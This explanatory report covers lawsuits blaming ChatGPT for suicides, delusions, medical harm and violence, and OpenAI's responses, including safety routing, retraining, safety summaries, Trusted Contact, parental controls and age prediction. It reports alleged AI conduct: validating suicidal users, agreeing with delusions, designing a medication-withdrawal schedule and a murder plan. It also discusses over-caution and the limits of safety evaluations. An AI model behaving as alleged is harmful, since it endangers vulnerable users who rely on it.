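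OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, said that the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal. In December the company added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, so the public may see more of the record.

The two sides seem to agree that Adam Raine was vulnerable before he used ChatGPT. His parents quote him telling it that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. They don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause of his death, but his earlier suicidal thoughts make causation harder to prove, because he might have died anyway. Those thoughts also make ChatGPT's alleged replies look worse, because he had told it about them.

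The 100 referrals also help both sides. They suggest that ChatGPT often did what OpenAI's rules required, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had dismantled its safeguards. But they also mean that the model responded to signs of danger more than 100 times while the conversations continued as before. A chatbot can give someone a helpline number in one reply and dangerous information in another. If the transcripts show both, a jury will have to decide how much weight to give the referrals.

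OpenAI also argues that "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" caused or contributed to any harm, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company points out that its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm and tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of factual information.

This is the weakest part of the defence. Foreseeable misuse doesn't necessarily defeat a design claim, and OpenAI clearly foresaw this kind, because its Model Spec contains sample answers to suicidal users. The warning about factual information is also irrelevant, because the Raines allege that ChatGPT validated their son's despair and helped him act on it, not that it misinformed him.

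### The suits that followed

Later plaintiffs blame a wider range of behaviour, and much of it has nothing to do with the self-harm rules.

| Suits | Behaviour they blame | Part of the tuning at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide cases | Validating suicidal thoughts, helping with plans, replacing family and friends | Self-harm rules, long conversations, response to flagged messages |
| Delusion and murder-suicide cases | Agreeing with false beliefs and building on them | Sycophancy |
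| Medical cases | Giving specific advice that delayed or replaced treatment | Limits on professional advice |
| Violence cases | Encouraging an attack or helping to plan one | Refusals, and what staff do about threats |
| State suits | Harmful advice, emotional manipulation, and false promises of safety | Sycophancy and age limits, but also the company's public claims |

Plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI in California courts in November 2025. They blame several suicides and mental-health crises on what the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) calls "psychologically manipulative and affirming responses." Relatives of people who died brought four of the suits, including the Shamblins', and three plaintiffs sued over harm to themselves.

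Their lawyers then asked the courts to handle these cases together with the Raines'. The petition, filed with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lists the same five design features as the Raines do, in almost identical words, although different law firms represent the plaintiffs. The repetition shows that the lawyers share a theory, but independent evidence that the theory is right would have to come from the chat logs and OpenAI's internal documents.

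OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it for all twelve cases on 3 February 2026. He found the cases complex and suitable for joint management, and he paused most activity until a new judge took over. He did not consider whether ChatGPT was defective or had harmed anyone. Later that month, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases. It asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that early filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

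In one of the twelve suits, First County Bank sued on behalf of a woman's estate. Her 56-year-old son killed her and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Two of OpenAI's arguments against the Raines would help it less here, because referrals to a suicide helpline don't correct a delusion and the mother was not the user who accepted the terms of use.

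In another delusion case, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his false beliefs and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He blames ChatGPT both for agreeing with him and for how it handled a crisis.

The medical suits of 2026 concern advice more than emotional support. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In late October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for stopping the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence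 (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told the assistant to give information on medical questions, but not "definitive advice" that a licensed professional should give. A personal schedule for stopping a drug would seem to break that rule, if OpenAI still had a similar one when the woman used ChatGPT. Plaintiffs in cases like hers could therefore argue that the Model Spec set a reasonable standard and ChatGPT failed to meet it, which is the opposite of how the Raines use the document.

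Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence against third parties. A suit reported in November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). A woman alleges in a federal case in Florida that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

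Families were still suing over suicides in October 2026. That month Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### The state suits

Ten states sued OpenAI between June and October 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. Florida sued first, in June, under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

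The eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. The states' examples of harm include help with suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and poor tax advice. They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. They also object to its collection of children's data and to the age ratings it claimed for its app. Some of their complaints have little to do with conversation, such as Iowa's separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

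A state that sues over deceptive claims generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so it can avoid the hardest question in the Raines' case. But the state's main complaint is that OpenAI didn't deliver what it promised, and OpenAI could respond by making ChatGPT safer or by promising less. The claims about manipulation and children's data would be harder to answer by changing the wording.

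As of early December 2026, no court was known to have ruled on the merits of any of these suits. OpenAI's motion to dismiss in the Florida State University case could produce an early decision on whether the company must warn people about a dangerous user. That decision would not settle whether GPT-4o was badly tuned. To judge the tuning, a court would need to see the transcripts in context and OpenAI's records of how it trained and tested the model.

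## How does ChatGPT now detect and handle a person in distress?

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), posted the day Adam Raine's parents sued, lists the safeguards ChatGPT already had for people in distress. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and reply with sympathy. The models refer people who express suicidal intent to a helpline, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK. Separate filters block replies that break the rules, with stricter settings for minors and people who haven't logged in. In very long sessions, ChatGPT suggests taking a break.

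In the same post, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might offer a hotline when someone first mentions suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the rules. The filters also sometimes underrated how serious a message was and let through content they should have blocked. OpenAI said it was adjusting the filters' thresholds.

Adjusting a threshold helps only if the filter detects some sign of risk, and according to the Raines, it detected none in their son's last photograph. Problems in long conversations are harder to fix because they come from the model itself, which engineers have to retrain.

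OpenAI had also concentrated on acute self-harm and done less about other emergencies. It gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and encourage it with curious questions. OpenAI wanted it to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest. Because this user sounds delighted, a filter that looks for despair would probably miss them.

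### Safety routing

OpenAI's first new measure was to change which model replies to a person in distress. ChatGPT already had a router, a program that chooses between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published by OpenAI on 2 September 2025, announced that the router would soon also look for signs of acute distress and send those conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, even if the user had chosen another model. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models apply its safety rules more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

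By 28 September OpenAI was testing the routing system on users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained it in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). When someone who has chosen GPT-4o sends a message that the router detects as sensitive, another model answers it. The router decides message by message, so GPT-4o can answer the next one. ChatGPT will name the active model if asked, but users who don't ask may never learn of the switch.

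Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress because it includes bereavements and break-ups that aren't emergencies. Neither description included a threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell how much distress it took to cause a switch. Many users were angry at losing the model they had picked. Deciding message by message means a mistake affects only one reply, but a person in real trouble could find the tone changing from one reply to the next.

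On 3 October OpenAI changed the router to send people in distress to GPT-5 Instant, the faster default model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that engineers had retrained it to handle these conversations "just as well as GPT-5 Thinking". The change applied to people who had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT, which implies that anyone who had picked a reasoning model kept it.

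Test scores that OpenAI published the next month complicate the claim that the two models were equally good. The scores appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a safety report on the next pair of models. Each score is the share of replies to deliberately difficult conversations that contained nothing OpenAI's policies forbid.

| Subject of the test | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant, 15 August | GPT-5 Instant, 3 October |
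|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 46.6% | 25.1% | 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 81.2% | 68.8% | 98.6% |
| Self-harm: user's intent | 95.9% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 97.9% | 85.8% | 94.3% |

If these scores are a fair guide, the September router worked well for people who were suicidal but poorly for people who were losing touch with reality. GPT-5 Thinking failed more than half of the difficult conversations about delusions, though the August version of GPT-5 Instant did worse. The October change greatly improved responses to people with delusions, but it may have made responses to people at risk of self-harm slightly worse.

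### The October 2025 retraining

The retraining began with guides that describe good and bad replies in each kind of sensitive conversation. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped over several months. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated different models' replies or advised on the approach. When OpenAI published the results on 27 October, it also extended the self-harm section of its Model Spec to cover delusions and mania. A new section discourages language that could isolate users or make them dependent on the assistant.

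In one sample conversation that shows the aim of OpenAI's new training, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The approved reply acknowledges the fear but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then offers breathing and grounding exercises, suggests talking to a professional or a trusted person, gives the crisis line and asks which part feels most frightening. A sycophantic reply would have accepted the aircraft story, and an over-cautious one might have given only the phone number.

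OpenAI measured the change in three ways:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with the 15 August model | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
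| Automated score on more than 1,000 hard conversations, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The headline claim of a 65–80% fall comes from the second row. It is a relative figure, and OpenAI gave no starting rate. A 65% fall would leave a rate of 3.5% if the August model went wrong in 10% of these conversations, but 0.35% if it went wrong in 1%. OpenAI was also adding other safeguards during the period the suicide figure covers, so that fall can't all be credited to retraining.

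The automated scores exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that staff built the new tests around cases that existing models got wrong, so the August model was bound to score badly, and almost any model with different weaknesses would have looked better. When OpenAI reported the tests again in November, the August model's score for emotional reliance had risen from 51% to 69%, and the gain of six percentage points reported in October for suicidal intent had disappeared.

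Other language models graded the replies. OpenAI's addendum defines the measure as whether a reply avoids forbidden content, so a reply can pass without being very useful. A model that became more guarded with every sad user might score very well, which makes these tests a poor measure of over-caution.

The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, because people with relevant training read more than 1,800 replies. They found smaller improvements, of 39–52%, though they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time, while two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. Given this disagreement, a score of 92% from an automated grader can't mean that nine in ten clinicians would approve of each reply.

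OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the hard cases and did the grading with its own models and clinicians from its network. Three different measures all showed a large improvement, so there was probably some real improvement, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

OpenAI had admitted in August that long conversations were a weakness, and it later reported over 95% reliability in them on a new set of difficult examples. GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model announced on 12 November, lost some of the earlier gains. Scores fell from 94% to 88% on delusions and mania and from 99% to 95% on emotional reliance, though the model still did far better than the August one. OpenAI also tried GPT-5.1 Instant on real users and found a slight improvement on mental health and a possible decline on emotional reliance. It had little confidence in either result, because bad replies are so rare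 that a small trial catches very few.

### Why most alarms are false

Crises are also hard to detect because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Counting all of them as in crisis gives 1,500 people per 1,000,000 users. A hypothetical detector might catch 90% of those people and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. Both accuracy figures are assumed for illustration, not measurements of OpenAI's system.

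The detector correctly flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people in crisis and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so only about 12% of its 11,335 flags are correct. People who are not in crisis outnumber those who are by more than 600 to one, so even a 1% error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

Engineers can raise the threshold, but then they miss more people. Suppose that a stricter setting catches 70% of crises and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other users:

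| Assumed setting | Crises found | Crises missed | False positives | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Strict | 1,050 | 450 | about 1,000 | 51% |

The stricter setting wrongly flags about 9,000 fewer people but misses 300 more who are in crisis. Which setting is better depends on what happens after a flag, so no calculation can settle it. A false positive does very little harm if another model simply gives a thoughtful answer to the student who feels hopeless about a chemistry exam, but it does much more if ChatGPT ends the conversation or contacts someone.

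False positives are a bigger problem for routing because it classifies messages rather than people. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, the sensitive detector would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag 9,995, or about 22 wrong flags for each correct one. A real router can probably do better by using earlier messages as evidence.

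OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same problem affects its 0.15% estimate, because OpenAI has to detect these conversations before it can count them. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

The volume of flags also limits how much people can review by hand. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At that scale, the sensitive detector would produce about 11 million flags a week. A company can route that many messages automatically, but it needs a much higher threshold for sending a conversation to a human reviewer.

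### Safety summaries

Warning signs can also be spread over several chats. Someone may say in one chat that they want to die, then open a new chat two days later with a question that looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries" to connect such chats.

A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about an earlier chat. If a later chat raises a related and serious safety concern, ChatGPT can take the note into account. It might then withhold a detail it would otherwise have given, try to calm the situation or suggest something safer. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time and says they are not a general memory of the user. Mental health experts helped OpenAI decide when to create a note, how much of the past to include and how long ChatGPT should consider it. For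 now the notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

At the same time, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT to notice risk that builds up within one long conversation. In its difficult tests of such conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests that ran across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Again OpenAI gave no starting scores, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT now replies safely. An improvement of 50% could mean going from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

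OpenAI also had the notes scored more than 4,000 times. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note can affect later chats, whereas a false positive in routing affects one reply. A dark joke or a question asked on a friend's behalf could lead to a safety summary that makes ChatGPT more cautious with that user for as long as the note lasts.

OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries in everyday chats. OpenAI was right to test this, because the other scores can't show whether ChatGPT has become needlessly cautious. But an average over everyday chats could easily hide a worse experience for the few people whose summaries are wrong.

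### Trusted contacts

Until 2026, ChatGPT could urge a suicidal adult to call a friend but had no feature for contacting one. OpenAI staff reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could report an imminent threat to the police. In August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began releasing on 7 May 2026, is a compromise between doing nothing and calling the authorities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how it works:

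1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept, and either of them can end the arrangement later.
2. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.
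4. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app.

The message explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to do so. It includes no quotations or transcripts. Human review is essential because a system that alerted friends automatically would probably send many false alarms. But an hour is a long time in an emergency, so ChatGPT still refers people to helplines and emergency services.

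ChatGPT's crisis feature protects only people who set it up beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found in September that ChatGPT did little to tell people about it. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned, and a colleague who opened a new account didn't see it either. When the colleague asked about it in a voice chat, the assistant suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI replied that the feature wasn't yet available by voice and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no figures.

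Suicide-prevention specialists told NPR that letting users choose a contact has merit. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University would ideally offer the option to every user before any emergency. In focus groups held by Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide-prevention nonprofit, people who live with suicidal thoughts said they wanted to be able to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman was more doubtful. She said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and that those who have never confided in anyone may be reluctant to name a contact at a chatbot's suggestion. OpenAI could reach more people by asking everyone at sign-up, as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact.

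### The current default models

Most of the models discussed here are no longer in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant in February 2026. Since October, ordinary chats have run on GPT-6 Sol for the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and on GPT-6 Luna for the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Routing probably matters less than it did in September 2025, when it could move a user off a model with much weaker training.

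According to OpenAI's published design as of May 2026, ChatGPT refuses to give self-harm instructions, tries to calm the conversation, shows local crisis services and encourages the user to contact people they trust. In the most serious cases, it also uses safety summaries and Trusted Contact.

A new default model can still handle some aspects of distress worse than the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the August models that came before GPT-6, describes a test in which software plays a distressed user and adapts to what the assistant writes. Graders check every reply, not only the last. In the self-harm version, GPT-5.5 Instant followed the rules in 96.7% of its replies after a June update. Its replacements, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, followed them in 90.1% and 91.1%. For Sol, the share of replies that broke the rules tripled, from about 3% to 10%.

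OpenAI released both models anyway. It had seen no rise in undesired replies when it tested them with real users, and it promised to investigate why the two results differed. The simulated conversations are harsher than ordinary use, and OpenAI generally runs its safety tests without ChatGPT's outer filters. Still, the trial with users offers only modest reassurance, because OpenAI had warned in November 2025 that such trials can't measure rare failures precisely. Sol did about as well as the model it replaced on the standard self-harm test, which grades only the final reply. The drop appeared in long, changing conversations, where OpenAI had admitted a weakness a year earlier.

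*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) shows that OpenAI still uses the simulated conversations to test its current models. It has also added MentalHealthBench, a public set of tests that it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. MentalHealthBench also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and people supporting someone else, so it is more likely to catch an assistant that treats ordinary unhappiness as a crisis.

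The best outside evidence comes from Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. The newest models it tested came out in July, so the results don't cover GPT-5.6's August update or GPT-6.

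Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis, which supports OpenAI's claim of general improvement. The models still sometimes handle creative writing and roleplay about suicide poorly. Such a request may come from a novelist or from someone describing their own plans, and the wording may not show which.

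## How does ChatGPT treat users it thinks are minors?

OpenAI gives a stricter version of ChatGPT to any account that seems to belong to a teenager. Unlike crisis detection, which responds to what someone writes, this version applies whatever the conversation is about. The company added parental controls in September 2025, written rules for teenage users in December and automatic age prediction in January 2026. In August 2026 it combined these with new study tools as ChatGPT for Teens, which runs inside the ordinary app.

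OpenAI also planned to relax the rules for adults once it could tell them from teenagers. It shelved the best-known part of that plan, an "adult mode", in March 2026.

### Parental controls

OpenAI launched the controls on 29 September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts. Either can send the invitation, and nothing happens until the other accepts. Linking switches on a filter that reduces graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only the parent can switch the filter off. The parent can also:

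- block ChatGPT during set "quiet hours";
- switch off voice chat, image generation or memory;
- keep the teenager's conversations out of model training.

OpenAI has since added switches for study tools, health data and web access, listed in its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Nearly all the features are on by default, but quiet hours are off. A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing therefore gets the content filter and the safety alerts, but few other limits.

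Parents can't read their child's conversations, but OpenAI sends them safety alerts, which first covered self-harm. In July 2026 OpenAI began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish version of its launch post for parental controls. In August it added alerts about eating disorders. As with Trusted Contact, trained reviewers check flagged conversations about self-harm or eating disorders before OpenAI alerts the parent, and the alert doesn't include quotes from the conversation. If OpenAI detects an imminent threat to life and can't reach a parent, it may contact the police.

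OpenAI admitted at launch that some alerts would be false alarms, and said it would rather alert a parent than stay silent. A false alarm may reveal to a parent something the teenager wanted to keep private, and in some families the parent contributes to the teenager's problems.

A teenager can easily avoid the controls by declining the invitation or by unlinking the accounts at any time. OpenAI tells the parent about the unlinking, but the parent loses the settings and the alerts. A teenager could also open a second account with a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in. Torney and Radesky write in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that outsiders don't know how many families have linked accounts, and that few families use parental controls on social media. Robbie Torney, who works for Common Sense Media, had called the controls "a good starting point" in OpenAI's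 launch announcement.

The alerts may fail even when families link accounts. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment published by Common Sense Media, testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents. They spent between a few minutes and an hour on each, explicitly describing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert. Longer tests, with hundreds of messages over several weeks, produced four alerts. Two came before the August launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. The other two came after the launch, both within an hour of testing on those subjects.

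The institute concluded that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one conversation is. That may be right, but four alerts are too few to establish what triggers them. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and some of the test accounts had not been linked that long. Others had, though the institute doesn't say how many. The three-hour requirement also can't explain the alert that took three days, because the testers had been using that account for weeks.

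### The Under-18 Principles

On 18 December 2025 OpenAI added a section on users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. OpenAI built these Under-18 Principles on four commitments:

- Put a teenager's safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals.
- Encourage offline relationships and help from trusted people.
- Treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or handling them as adults.
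- Be transparent about what they can expect.

Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should take extra care with teenagers over self-harm, romantic or sexual roleplay, explicit content, drugs and dangerous activities, body image, and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The rest of the Model Spec still applies. If a 15-year-old wants help hiding from their parents that an older friend is drunk when driving them home, ChatGPT should presumably decline to write the cover story, explain the danger and help them work out which adult to tell. If the risk is imminent, it should urge them to contact emergency services. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the guidance on teenagers.

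At least in principle, the third commitment discourages over-caution, because lecturing a teenager about every mention of beer is condescending.

OpenAI tightened the rules on relationships when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the assistant should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the rules also forbid terms of endearment. These rules cover much of the behaviour that Megan Garcia blamed in Character.AI's characters. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Ortutay in an interview for *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (2026) that staff had looked for cues in the model's replies that might lead a teenager to form a relationship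 with it.

ChatGPT doesn't yet follow all of these rules reliably. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it still talked like a friend when testers treated it as a person. After the launch, it failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that child psychiatrists had judged necessary. The institute rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it is safe.

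The institute says that some protections got worse with the new teen mode, but its comparison can't show that the mode was responsible, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The referral figure counts only missed referrals, so it can't measure over-caution, and neither can OpenAI's own tests.

The homework features are easy to avoid. With study mode off, ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 of the institute's runs, although it showed a reminder to use study mode in 91% of them. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments. Parents can schedule "study hours", but a teenager can get around them by deleting a prefix in the message box.

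Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Axios that teenagers without a safe version of ChatGPT would use a less safe model. She is probably right about many of them, but her argument depends on how well ChatGPT's protections work.

### How age prediction works

ChatGPT's teen rules don't protect a teenager whom OpenAI takes for an adult. People who say they are under 18 get the teen version automatically, but OpenAI has to estimate everyone else's age. It said in *Building towards age prediction* (16 September 2025) that it was developing a system to do this. The rollout began on 20 January 2026 and was due to reach the EU a few weeks later.

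OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals used to predict a user's age: the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and how they use ChatGPT over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses. If the prediction is uncertain or there is too little information, the system is supposed to give the user the teen version.

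The age estimate can change, so an adult who has used ChatGPT for months may suddenly get the teen version. The account stays open, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. In the meantime, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, content about extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. An adult horror writer, for example, could lose help with a murder scene. OpenAI also stops showing the user ads.

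The adult can appeal through Persona, the verification company that Character.AI also uses. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If it confirms that the user is 18 or older, OpenAI removes the restrictions, usually within an hour, and stops estimating that user's age.

If the system wrongly classifies a teenager with a linked account as an adult, OpenAI removes the parental controls and stops the alerts. It notifies the parent, but only the teenager can verify their age, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. The family may then have to link the accounts again, and the teenager would have to accept the link.

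In practice, the system seems slower to suspect that a user is a teenager than OpenAI's stated default suggests. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers registered some accounts as adults, then told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI never switched the accounts to the teen version, even after many days of testing. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (February 2026) reports the same gap across AI chatbots, finding that they can estimate a user's age but do nothing when they identify a child, contrary to the companies' own policies.

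The institute's testers were presumably adults with adults' habits, so a system that considered every signal may have been right to doubt their claim to be 13. But such a system could also wrongly doubt a real 13-year-old who had lied about their age at sign-up and then told the truth.

### The privacy objection

Age prediction requires OpenAI to analyse the habits of people who have done nothing to suggest that they are children. If it mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult has to show their face or passport to third-party software to get the normal product back. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* points out that this appeal relies on traditional biometric checks, even though the prediction system is new. In *Now ChatGPT is Implementing "Age Verification"*, a user called jayrtaylor warned that Persona, the company doing the checks,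 would store this information forever and might sell it.

OpenAI replies that Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and that OpenAI never receives either, only a date of birth or an estimated age. If Persona keeps to those terms, the claim about permanent storage is wrong. Users can keep using the teen version without verifying their age, and anyone can email OpenAI to object to how it uses their data for age prediction.

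That addresses concerns about submitting documents better than concerns about age prediction. Verifying one's age stops the predictions, but OpenAI doesn't show the option in the settings of accounts it already considers adult. Adults whose age the system has guessed correctly may have no way to stop the predictions except through the email address. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age* explains that local law in some places requires some users to verify their age before they can continue, and describes the checks in Italy. OpenAI acknowledged the trade-off in September 2025, saying that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

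### How many people it gets wrong

OpenAI's pages on age prediction give no error rate. The best-known figure, about 12% in internal tests, comes from a Wall Street Journal report cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives about 10%. No later figure is public, and the system may have improved since.

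Reports differ on which mistake the figure describes, and the difference matters. Outlook Business links it to minors accessing adult content, which suggests that 12% of minors passed as adults. The Next Web takes its figure to mean that one user in ten could be put in the wrong group. With more than a billion weekly users, that would be about 100 million people, most of them probably adults.

Suppose the first reading is right and one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 100 million people, are under 18. The system would treat 12 million minors as adults. The true number could be lower, because minors who give their real age get the teen version without the system having to predict their age.

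As with crisis detection, a lower threshold would catch more of those 12 million but misjudge more adults. The adult error rates below are invented to show the effect among 100 million minors and 900 million adults:

| Assumed setting | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Share of teen-version accounts held by adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12%, or 12 million | 3%, or 27 million | 23% |
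| Middle | 6%, or 6 million | 6%, or 54 million | 36% |
| Strict | 2%, or 2 million | 15%, or 135 million | 58% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one protects 6 million more minors and restricts 27 million more adults, or between four and five adults for each minor. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one protects only 4 million more minors and restricts another 81 million adults, about 20 for each minor. Under the strict setting, most people in the teen version would be adults. Changing the threshold can't reduce both the number of minors missed and the number of adults restricted, though a better prediction model could.

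### Adult mode

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT too restrictive for many users while trying to protect people with mental health problems. He said the company would now relax most of the restrictions and, in December, with age checks more fully in place, allow erotica for verified adults.

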